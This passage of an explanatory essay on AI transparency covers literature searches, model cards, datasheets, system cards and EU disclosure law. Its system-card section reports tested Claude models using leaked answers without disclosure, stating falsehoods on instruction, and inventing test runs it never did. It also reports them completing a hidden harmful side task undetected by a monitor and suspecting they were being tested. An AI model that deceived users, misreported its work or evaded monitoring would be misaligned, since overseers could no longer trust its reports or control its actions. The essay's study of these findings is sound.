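
Recall is also harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant papers. A rough check is to collect some relevant papers in another way and see how many of them the search finds. Arnold and colleagues' review allows an estimate of this kind. After screening, they had 32 studies from their keyword search, and they found 7 more by following citations. The keyword search therefore found at most about 82% of the studies that met their criteria, and less if the citations missed some as well. (Their screening figures do not quite add up, since 48 results minus 21 exclusions leaves 27, so this percentage is approximate.)

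Some recent studies used very narrow or very broad searches. *Multiplex coupling* (2026), which tests a method for mapping research fields, collected 3,628 articles with "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title. Nearly all should be relevant, but the search misses any article whose title uses only "interpretability" or "transparency". Such a search is acceptable for testing a method but would be a poor way to find everything on the subject.

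*Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) used 19 search terms, including "Transparency in AI", "Explainable AI", "Interpretable AI", "Open Source AI" and "Green AI". The list covers both meanings of transparency and several other subjects. The review is partly about how open the makers of well-known language models are, but its search terms leave out "model card", "datasheet" and "documentation", which would be the most useful ones for that subject.

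### How to search better

The simplest way to improve the search is to combine "transparency" with words that only one of the two literatures is likely to use. The combinations below are starting points, and their format will need small changes for most databases.

| Looking for | Possible search |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | "model card" OR "system card" OR "datasheets for datasets" OR (transparency AND (disclosure OR documentation OR reporting)) |
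| Interpretability | interpretability OR interpretable OR explainability OR "explainable AI" |
| Older safety papers on model internals | transparency AND ("AI safety" OR "AI alignment" OR "inner workings") |

Document names such as "model card" work well as search terms because people who study neural networks rarely use them for anything else, but they cover only part of the subject. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) studies documents that tell the public about government use of AI, and compares them to privacy policies. The paper is entirely about disclosure, but a search for "model card" might well miss it. The first search in the table therefore also includes more general words.

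Exclusions are riskier. For someone interested in disclosure, adding "NOT explainability NOT interpretability" to a search for "transparency" would helpfully remove Kowald and colleagues' review, whose abstract names explainability. But more than two-thirds of the highly cited "transparency" papers in the CSET study named another trustworthiness term, most often one of these two. The exclusion would remove many of them whatever their main subject, including any paper that mentions explainability only to distinguish it from transparency. It is safer to rank such papers lower or read their abstracts last.

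It also helps to check which parts of a record the database searches. A title search gives few irrelevant results but misses a lot. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues explain that a "topic" search in Web of Science covers the title, abstract, authors' keywords and "Keywords Plus". Keywords Plus are phrases that the database adds automatically because they often occur in the titles of the works a paper cites. A paper on model cards that cites many articles on explainable AI could therefore turn up in a search for explainability even if its authors never used the word.

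Citation chaining depends less on vocabulary than keyword searching does. The searcher starts with a few relevant papers, then looks through the works they cite and newer papers that cite them. Arnold and colleagues needed this step because their search terms were "AI documentation", "data cards", "model cards" and "system cards", while some of the best-known proposals in their review go by other names, such as datasheets, data statements and fact sheets.

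The results of following citations depend heavily on the starting papers, though. Kowald and colleagues also followed citations, but found none of the documentation papers that Arnold and colleagues cite. Researchers tend to cite others in their own field, so a chain of citations that starts with explainable AI may never leave it. A starting paper that mixes the meanings leads into both literatures at once. Smith and colleagues, who list model cards among explainability tools, cite an analysis of 32,111 model cards alongside surveys of explainable AI, so someone following their references would have to sort the two literatures again. The original papers on model cards and datasheets are better starting points for disclosure. For the older safety work, Hubinger's overview and Critch and Krueger's report would do.

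In CSET's *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) applied the same idea on a larger scale, using a map of science that groups papers into more than 120,000 clusters by their citations. They found 18 clusters in which at least 25% of the papers contained one of the 13 keywords. They then checked the titles of the most central papers in each cluster and found that all were relevant to trustworthy AI, including some that did not use the keywords.

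*Who cares about trust?*, a guide to the results from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the 18 clusters contained 29,858 articles from the previous five years. One large cluster covers explainable machine learning, and another covers a smaller subject, explaining systems that learn by trial and error. People who want research on explaining models can start with these clusters and find papers whether the authors wrote "interpretability", "explainability" or "transparency".

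The clusters are much less helpful for disclosure. Transparency appears in 1,867 clusters across the map, but it is not the most common keyword in any of the 18 selected clusters, and none of them has documentation as its main subject. The selection also depends on keywords, so a cluster whose authors mostly write "documentation" or "reporting" may have too few papers containing one of the 13 terms to reach 25%. ETO warns that the map almost certainly contains relevant articles outside the 18 clusters. Someone studying disclosure would probably do better to ignore the selection, find the cluster that contains the original model-card paper, and look for related work from there.

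## What model cards, datasheets and system cards contain

Model cards and datasheets borrow from older industries the idea that a supplier should tell buyers what a part does, how it performed in tests and what not to use it for. Neither format aims to explain a model's computation. System cards came later and are much longer. Some also report what developers find when they look inside a model, which the earlier documents mostly left out.

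### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a one- or two-page record, so that people could learn about its failures before using it. Companies had already released face-analysis software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only after the software was in use.

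The record has nine sections. The right-hand column below shows how the team filled them in for a small neural network that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What belongs in it | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network |
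| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Age and gender |
| Metrics | Which errors the developers measure, and why | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing it | Test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
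| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise a minimum | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice | No results by race or skin type; only two genders |

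In the section on factors, developers list everything that might affect performance, then state which factors they tested and explain any difference. For the smile detector, the first list includes race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The team tested none of these because no public dataset of smiles had the necessary labels. The example card therefore has no results for skin type, although errors on darker-skinned people were a major reason for proposing model cards. But readers can see that gap, which an average accuracy figure would not have shown.

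Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and they cite a 1976 American court case to explain why. Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The court pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so neither group included Black women. Similarly, if developers report a model's error rates only for women and for Black people separately, the results can hide a high error rate for Black women.

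### Reading the smile detector's errors

The smile detector produces a score, and the card reports its errors at a threshold of 0.5. Above the threshold, a face counts as smiling. The model can see a smile that isn't there or miss one that is, and the card measures each mistake in two ways:

false positive rate = unsmiling faces called smiling / all unsmiling faces

false negative rate = smiling faces called unsmiling / all smiling faces

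false discovery rate = unsmiling faces called smiling / all faces called smiling

false omission rate = smiling faces called unsmiling / all faces called unsmiling

(The card's own wording for the last two is muddled, so these are the standard definitions.)

At this threshold, all four types of error range from 4% to 14%, but the false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for the other groups. This means the model is wrong more often when it labels an older man as smiling. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, so the model misses more of their real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the detector may suit an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo album, but may be a poor choice for a diverse audience. They suggest more training on pictures of older men.

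Any one of these rates is easy to misread on its own. In an invented example, a detector treats two groups alike. It wrongly reports a smile in 10% of unsmiling faces and misses 10% of real smiles. In the first group, 500 of 1,000 photos show a smile. The detector reports 500 smiles, 50 of them wrongly, so its false discovery rate is 10%. In the second group, only 200 of 1,000 photos show a smile. The detector reports 260 smiles, 80 of them wrongly, so the rate rises to 31%. A high false discovery rate for older men might therefore mean that the model handles their faces badly, or only that they smile less in the photos. Comparing it with the false positive rate for the same group would help distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to publish all four rates.

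The rates can't show why the model makes its mistakes. It may confuse wrinkles with smile lines, or its training data may have included too few older men. To find out, someone would have to run further experiments or examine the network, neither of which is part of the card.

The paper's other example is a classifier called TOXICITY, which scores online comments by how likely people are to find them rude or disrespectful. The team tested two versions on artificial sentences made by putting different identity terms into the same templates. Version 1 performed badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". After the developers worked on the problem, version 5 performed much more evenly across terms. Some users had noticed the fault in version 1, and Mitchell and colleagues think a card at launch might have helped the developers catch it earlier. The example shows that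 a card describes one version of a model and soon goes out of date.

The model card format gives companies a lot of freedom over what they disclose. Mitchell and colleagues write that the section on model details should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. When developers cannot fully describe their training data, the paper asks for basic facts, such as how the data divides among the relevant groups. The TOXICITY card, for example, lists the model's training data as proprietary and describes it only as comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times* that crowdworkers labelled as toxic or not.

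In "Model Cards for Model Reporting", Mitchell and colleagues mention methods for looking inside a model only once. They list saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, among several optional details that a developer might add. Neither example card includes a saliency map. The format therefore allowed for interpretability findings from the start but did not require them.

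They also acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results, so they recommend outside audits and adversarial testing too. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks*, adds that researchers who document their own work have a conflict of interest, since they want others to accept it, and that they may resort to boilerplate. Mohammad proposes an additional document about a whole task, such as recognising emotions, which people would read before deciding whether to build a system.

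*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) proposes replacing the model card's section on ethical considerations with one on risk management and another on trustworthiness, which would have entries for qualities such as reliability, privacy and transparency. It defines transparency as information about how developers built and trained the model and how the model arrives at its outputs, which covers both meanings of the term. A developer who filled in that entry with details of the training data could therefore appear to have explained the model's outputs as well.

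### Datasheets

Earlier in 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues had made a similar proposal for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Gebru co-wrote both papers. The name comes from electronics, where even a simple component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A model learns from its data, so a flaw in the data can affect everything built on it, much as a faulty capacitor can affect a whole circuit.

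The questions fall into seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. The samples below are paraphrases.

| Group | A sample question | Why a user might care |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who paid for the dataset? | The funder may have an interest in the results |
| Composition | Does it contain errors, noise or duplicates? | A model may learn the errors |
| Collection process | Did the people in the data consent to its collection and use? | Using it may break privacy law |
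| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? | A new task may need what the cleaning removed |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | Some uses may treat people unfairly |
| Distribution | Do export controls or other legal restrictions apply? | A company may not be free to use it |
| Maintenance | Will older versions stay available? | Repeating a study takes the same data |

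The group on preprocessing is perhaps the least obvious. Dataset creators often reduce text to a count of each word, which makes it useless for any task that depends on word order. A buyer who sees only the label "movie reviews" could easily miss this.

Datasheets are partly meant to help the people who write them. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They also oppose automating the process, because a program could fill in the number of records but would not make creators consider whether the people in a dataset's photographs had agreed to be included.

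The team revised the questions for about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Product teams tended to avoid it, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. The final wording discourages plain yes-or-no answers. These changes suggest that a form's design affects how much people disclose, even when they have the same information. Audits have tested whether companies fill in such forms well.

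Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant as "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains. They concede that nobody can foresee every misuse, that the work takes time, and that honest answers may expose an organisation to legal risk. When a dataset is scraped from websites, its creators may have no way to ask for consent or learn who the people in it are. A dataset that changes every minute also needs different questions from one that never changes.

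Several related formats appeared around the same time. Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed for language datasets, add details about the speakers and the people who label the text, such as their native language or social background. IBM's FactSheets describe a whole AI service, including whether the datasets behind it have datasheets. Google's Data Cards began as a lighter version of datasheets. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has separate boxes for suitable and unsuitable uses, limited to known ones because no list could cover them all. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) recommended adding a few security questions to the original datasheet.

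### How system cards grew out of them

A model card describes a model, but a company that offers the model as a chatbot adds standing instructions, filters that block certain requests, and rules on who may use which features. A model that is fairly safe with these additions can be much less safe without them.

Companies began using the name "system card" in 2022. Meta used it for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI used it for a report on the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, compared answers from an early version of the model with answers from the launched version, so readers could see roughly what the safety work had changed. The card was closer to a report on dangerous-capability tests than to the two-page form of 2018.

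The names "model card" and "system card" still overlap, so a document's name is not a reliable guide to its contents. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, includes a list of corrections. On 6 February 2026, Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" on page 13. Four days later, it added a correction that refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card", although that document is also titled "System Card".

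Anthropic's system cards have grown much longer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who reviews most of them in detail, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the model's November 2025 card had about 150 pages, and in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the May 2026 card had 244. Other companies publish less. Mowshowitz described Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro as a brief overview that often mentioned a test without giving the result, though he noted that Anthropic's long card sometimes did this too. In *GPT 5.5*, he wrote that OpenAI's card for that model seemed "stingy" by comparison. These are one reader's opinions, but they show that calling a document a "system card" does not guarantee any particular amount of information.

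The cards have grown partly because the models can do more. A smile detector has one task and can make two kinds of mistake, while a general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice, operate a computer and help someone attack a network, and each of these needs its own tests. The cards also cover subjects that were not in the 2018 proposal, such as whether the model tries to deceive its testers and, in Anthropic's cards, whether it has welfare of its own.

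### What a card from 2026 contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two products have the same parameters. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, begins with much the same subjects in the same order. Most of the material in the Fable and Mythos card is of four kinds.

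**Facts about the making of the model.** The section on training data and process takes up one page. Anthropic writes that the model learned from a proprietary mix of public web content, datasets (some public, some private) and text that other models had generated. It names the web crawler, says that the crawler respects website owners' instructions, and gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. The section does not include a parameter count, a list of sources or a breakdown of the data by group. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for that breakdown as a minimum. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of the previous models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as undisclosed.

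The part of the cards on training has hardly changed while the rest has grown. Mowshowitz found nothing new in it for Opus 4.8 or for the next pair of models in November, as he wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card has more on training elsewhere, including roughly seven pages that review training data for problems such as cheating and lying in training exercises.

Disclosures of this kind can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but the training data also included the public test puzzles. Anthropic corrected the statement and explained that the scores in the card came from a separate set of puzzles not used in training. The error may have done little harm, but an outsider would have found it very hard to discover.

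**Results of behavioural tests** make up most of the card. One test checked whether Mythos 5.1 would tell the user where it had found an answer. Anthropic gave it programming tasks where the solution was already somewhere in the files, for instance in a newer copy of the same software. Anthropic reports that the model "used a leaked answer without disclosure 70.1% of the time". Several other Claude models had lower rates and several had higher, though the sample was too small to establish some of the differences.

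Another test measures honesty under pressure. Testers first find out what the model believes, then instruct it to state the opposite. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to comply than other recent Claude models, for example by claiming that the moon landing was fake. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the claim was false but judged the answer to be mostly harmless.

A model's written reasoning is text that it produces, like the answer itself, rather than a view of its internals, and it may leave out or misstate what led to the answer. Anthropic also treats it with caution. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring program noticing, the model succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and about 25% when it could not.

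Other AI models now do much of the testing. For its main behavioural audit, Anthropic had two models run about 4,100 investigations, most of which contained many separate conversations, and scored the results. The purpose is similar to that of Mitchell and colleagues' tests, but the method is very different. They tested a fixed model on a fixed set of photographs that anyone could obtain.

These documents can also describe safeguards. Anthropic explains that its models "are not released as is". Separate programs called classifiers look for dangerous requests and can end the conversation or hand it to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In the reported tests, Fable 5.1 passed conversations about cyberattacks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and those about restricted biology or AI research to Claude Opus 5.

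Anthropic repeated part of its audit with the safeguards switched on and found that overall behaviour was slightly worse on several measures, because the fallback model behaves a little less well than Fable 5.1, although it is also less able to give dangerous help. The difference between a model and a system matters most here, since nobody could have predicted this result from tests of Fable 5.1 alone.

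Safeguards can change while the model's parameters stay the same, so descriptions of them go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and noted within days that the first edition had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. Safeguards also differ between releases. In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust.

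Anthropic says it includes findings from inside the model because a sufficiently clever model could hide its intentions during tests, so good behaviour there might not mean much. Essentially the same worry led Hubinger and others to ask for "transparency tools" in 2020. It has also become more practical. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

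The main section on the subject is about four pages long. The method uses a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns the model's internal activity at one point in a text into an English sentence. Anthropic gave this tool to an investigator built on Claude and had it search conversations for places where the internal activity seemed to differ from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

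In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game. It offered two strategies and told the user that one of them "wins decisively" in its test runs, but it could not run code and had done no test runs. Where the model made this claim, the tool described it as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". If the description is accurate, some part of the model's internal state represented the claim as made up, so the model was not confused about what it had done.

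Another conversation simulated many months of emotional support for a user who had become very dependent on the model. The model behaved well, repeatedly encouraging the user to turn to friends and a therapist. No one mentioned a test, but the tool's descriptions suggested that the model treated the conversation as a scored exercise. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the conversation was a role-play or a test. This is some independent evidence for the tool's descriptions, though not for those of the earlier parts of the conversation.

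Anthropic lists ten such patterns, including cases where the model seems to have chosen a harmful action before it began reasoning about whether to take it. The company concludes that none of them indicates a significant problem with the model's goals.

Most of the card's overall verdicts combine several kinds of material. For example, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as "low" rather than "very low", because it is less certain after recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. No single result in the card is enough to derive that change, and a reader could accept every number and still disagree with the rating.

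### Who can check what a card reports?

Readers can check some of this themselves. A website owner can check server records to see whether Anthropic's web crawler obeys the site's instructions. Researchers can run public test questions on Fable 5.1 and compare the results, and anyone with an account can see what kinds of requests trigger a filter. These checks need only ordinary access to the product, but they are partial because Anthropic ran many of its tests on Mythos 5.1 or on special versions without safeguards.

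Findings about the model's internals are harder for outsiders to check. In the browser game example, a reader can tell from the model's behaviour in the conversation that it made up its test runs, because it could not run code. But the claim that the model internally represented the tests as invented depends entirely on the readout. To check that claim, an outsider would need the model's internal activity, which Anthropic does not publish, and a working copy of the tool that translates it.

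Even if the report is complete and honest, there are reasons to read it with caution. The activity came from an early version of Mythos 5.1, not the one that customers use. Anthropic applied the tool mainly to conversations that its monitoring had already marked as concerning, so the examples cannot show how common any of the patterns is. The tool is itself a trained model that writes plausible English, and the section gives no error rate for its descriptions, although it refers to a paper on the method. A phrase such as "inventing a narrative" is the tool's description of a pattern of numbers, even though it reads like a confession.

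Many of the findings Anthropic published are unflattering, including that its model makes up test results. A company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to publish them, so the individual examples are more believable. Anthropic's candor gives less support to its conclusion that none of the patterns is a serious concern, because that depends on conversations and readouts that only Anthropic can examine.

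The cards include some outside testing, but it may not address the same questions as the developer's own tests. Anthropic states that it ran most of the tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. For Opus 5.5, it published a summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had access through the programming interface for ten business days and tried to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR (2026) explains that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. The summary does not cover whether the model has particular alignment properties, so readers cannot use it to check what Anthropic reports about the model's intentions.

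A system card can therefore report findings about a model's internals without making those internals transparent to the public. Readers get the developer's account of what its researchers saw, which counts as disclosure and may be both true and important. If Anthropic released the parameters and the translation tool, independent researchers could repeat the readouts, try them on other conversations and look for mistakes, which a longer card would not let them do.

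## What transparency laws require and how the debate mixes the two meanings

Companies wrote the first model cards and system cards voluntarily. The European Union and several American states have since passed laws that require companies to disclose some of the same information, and these laws use the word "transparency" prominently. Most of their requirements concern only disclosure, but one sentence in the EU's AI Act can be read as also requiring systems whose outputs people can understand.

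| Law | What companies must disclose | Who receives it | Anything about internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for a high-risk system, including its accuracy and limits | Organisations that use the system | Disputed |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Authorities | General logic and design choices |
| AI Act, Article 50 | The fact that AI is involved | People who talk to the system or see its output | No |
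| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation of a general-purpose model and a summary of its training data | Authorities and firms that build on the model; the public gets only the summary | Architecture and size |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected | Not necessarily |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, facts about each model, risk assessments, serious incidents | The public, or in some cases only the state | No |
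| California, AB 2013 | Facts about training data | The public | No |

### When the EU's rules start

The AI Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". If a supermarket chain uses a hiring tool developed by a software firm, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and some systems that are part of regulated products.

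In 2026 the EU changed several of the Act's deadlines through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators hurried it through so that it would take effect before the old deadline of 2 August, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems, including Article 13, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the delay leaves time for the technical standards that companies will need.

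The other transparency rules mostly kept their dates. Article 53 has applied since August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2026. Article 50 has also applied since August 2026, although some providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking AI-generated content. The duties that clearly concern disclosure are now in force, but the one that might require more than disclosure will not apply for another year.

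### Telling people that AI is involved

The part of the Act with "transparency obligations" in its title has the least to do with how AI systems work. Under Article 50, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Organisations that use AI to detect people's emotions or sort them by biometric features must tell those people.

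Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, though an obviously satirical or fictional work needs only a notice that does not spoil it. They must label AI-written text on matters of public interest too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. There are exceptions for law enforcement. Any required disclosure must reach people by their first contact with the system or its output.

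A customer who learns that "Anna" at the help desk is a program knows something important about the conversation, but nothing about the program's training data, test results or computation. This is still disclosure, but people learn less about the system from it than they would from even a very short model card.

### What the makers of general-purpose models must hand over

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, the EU's term for roughly what others call foundation models. The developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities if they request it. It must also give information to firms that want to build the model into their own products, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

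Annex XII lists the minimum information that a model's provider must give to firms that build on the model. This includes the tasks the model is for, its licence, the kinds of data that went into it, and its "architecture and number of parameters". The last item covers only the model's general structure and size, and nobody has to explain the weights.

Companies can show that they comply with Article 53 by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers of general-purpose models, as the European Commission explains, while the chapter on safety and security matters only for the few companies with the most advanced ones. The transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that specifies, item by item, how much each recipient learns. These are some of the entries:

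| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Firms that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | About 20 words | About 20 words | About 20 words |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
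| Main steps of training | About 400 words | About 400 words | Nothing |
| How the company obtained and selected data | About 300 words | About 300 words | Nothing |
| How it cleaned and processed the data | About 300 words | About 300 words | About 300 words |

For example, the developer of a model with two trillion parameters would report "2.0 trillion" to the AI Office but tell its business customers only that the model has more than one trillion.

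The form has no column for the public. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), copied in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, merely encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation. The commitments to business customers are firmer. If they need more information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, the developer should normally supply it within 14 days.

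The form comes closest to a model's internals in its entry on training, which covers "the relevance of different parameters, as applicable". Taken literally, this would be impossible to answer for a large neural network, but the sample answer doesn't discuss any individual parameter. It describes a model that starts with random weights, learns to predict the next word, and then trains on data about human preferences. A developer could fill in the whole form correctly without knowing why the model gives any particular answer.

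Article 53 also has an exemption for free and open-source models. If the developer publishes the weights along with information on the architecture and how to use the model, it does not have to prepare either the documentation for authorities or the information for other firms. (The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful ones, and everyone still owes the public summary of training content.)

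The law thus accepts one kind of access as a partial replacement for another. That may suit researchers who want to study the weights, but it helps much less if a small firm wants to know how the developer cleaned the data, because the firm can't learn that from the weights.

### Must a high-risk system be explainable?

Authorities can get more information about high-risk systems. The technical documentation described in Annex IV includes the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and signed and dated test reports. Where relevant, it also includes "datasheets" on the training data, so Gebru and colleagues' term now appears in EU law.

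A provider can describe even a system's "general logic" without explaining the trained model. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring network could describe its layers, data and training goal, and add that it turns facts about an applicant into an estimated risk of default. This description would be accurate but would not explain why the network rejected a particular applicant.

Article 13 is harder to interpret. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Suppose the supermarket chain's hiring tool gives an applicant 62 points out of 100. People disagree about what the chain's staff must know to interpret that score.

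On one reading, instructions are enough if they tell staff what the points measure, how often the tool is wrong and for which applicants it does worse. Similarly, someone who hears that there is a 70% chance of rain can decide whether to take an umbrella without understanding the forecaster's model, as long as it rains on about 70% of such days.

Much of Article 13's wording supports this reading. The article requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's *output*, and it doesn't mention the system's internal computation. The transparency has to be "sufficient" and of an "appropriate type and degree", which leaves room for judgement. Most of the items that the instructions must contain would fit in a model card, including intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups.

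The list also includes the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". This condition would be unnecessary if every high-risk system had to have that ability, which suggests that the legislators expected some to lack it.

On the other reading, Article 13 requires explainable systems. Its first paragraph concerns how providers design and develop the system, and a separate paragraph covers the instructions. If a well-written manual satisfied both, the first paragraph would add nothing. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. Recruiters can hardly tell whether a tool has misjudged an applicant from only a score of 62 and a table of error rates. If they can see that a two-year gap in employment lowered the score, they can look into the reason for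 the gap.

A still more demanding version would require access to the system's decision logic, on the grounds that nobody can properly interpret an output without it. This fits the word "transparent" well, but the rest of Article 13 gives it little support.

Official and practical guidance draws on both readings. The European Commission's summary of *Article 13* uses "understand" where the law uses "interpret", which sounds slightly more demanding, though the summary is not binding. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, first presents the instructions as the way to make a system's operation transparent. It then recommends explainability techniques for several parts of the article, including the first paragraph. It says these techniques "can help", so a provider could reasonably conclude that explainability is useful but not compulsory.

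The reading that instructions can be enough seems more likely to be correct as a minimum, mainly because of the words "where applicable". But the first paragraph must have some effect of its own. A provider would probably violate it by selling a tool whose scores customers could not use sensibly even after reading the whole manual. How much transparency is required also depends on what deployers have to do with the system, so a tool that sorts applications for a human to read may need less than one whose scores nearly always decide the outcome. Technical standards may settle some of this before December 2027.

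Even if the more demanding reading prevails, it would not necessarily make the system's internals transparent. Article 13 contains no test of whether the reasons a system gives match its computation. The provider of the hiring tool could add a second program that produces plausible reasons for each score, and recruiters would then have explainability in the loose sense described earlier. Finding out whether the employment gap really lowered the score would require interpretability research or a simpler model.

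### The right to an explanation

Article 13 helps deployers, not applicants, so the applicant with 62 points has to rely on Article 86. That article gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. This right covers most of the systems in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

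The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The supermarket chain might tell the applicant that the tool ranked all 300 applications, that a manager read only the top 40, and that the applicant lost points for having no retail experience. The first two facts are about the chain's own procedure, so the chain can state them without knowing anything about the tool's internals. They might also be the most useful for a complaint, since they show that no person read the application.

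The third fact has to come from the tool. Deployers owe the explanation, but they usually depend on the provider for information about the system. If the provider has complied with Article 13 through instructions alone, neither of them may have a reliable way to explain why this applicant scored 62. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to a particular section of the Act, which does not include Article 86. An applicant could therefore have a right to an explanation from a deployer whose provider did not have to make one possible.

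BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively. This test is sensible because it starts from what the person needs to do. Someone who wants to correct an error in the data needs to know which facts the decision relied on, while someone who suspects discrimination may need figures on other applicants, which an explanation of a single case doesn't provide.

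According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, the right is unlikely to change much in practice. The right covers only certain high-risk systems and overlaps with a similar one in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It may matter most where a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system, since the GDPR's right mainly concerns fully automated decisions.

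The EU's rules are better described by who receives the information than by the single word "transparency". *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter in the guide *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, treats disclosure to regulators separately from disclosure to firms further down the supply chain. It also mentions a public database where companies must register high-risk systems, and describes the public's right to information as limited.

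### American laws and promises

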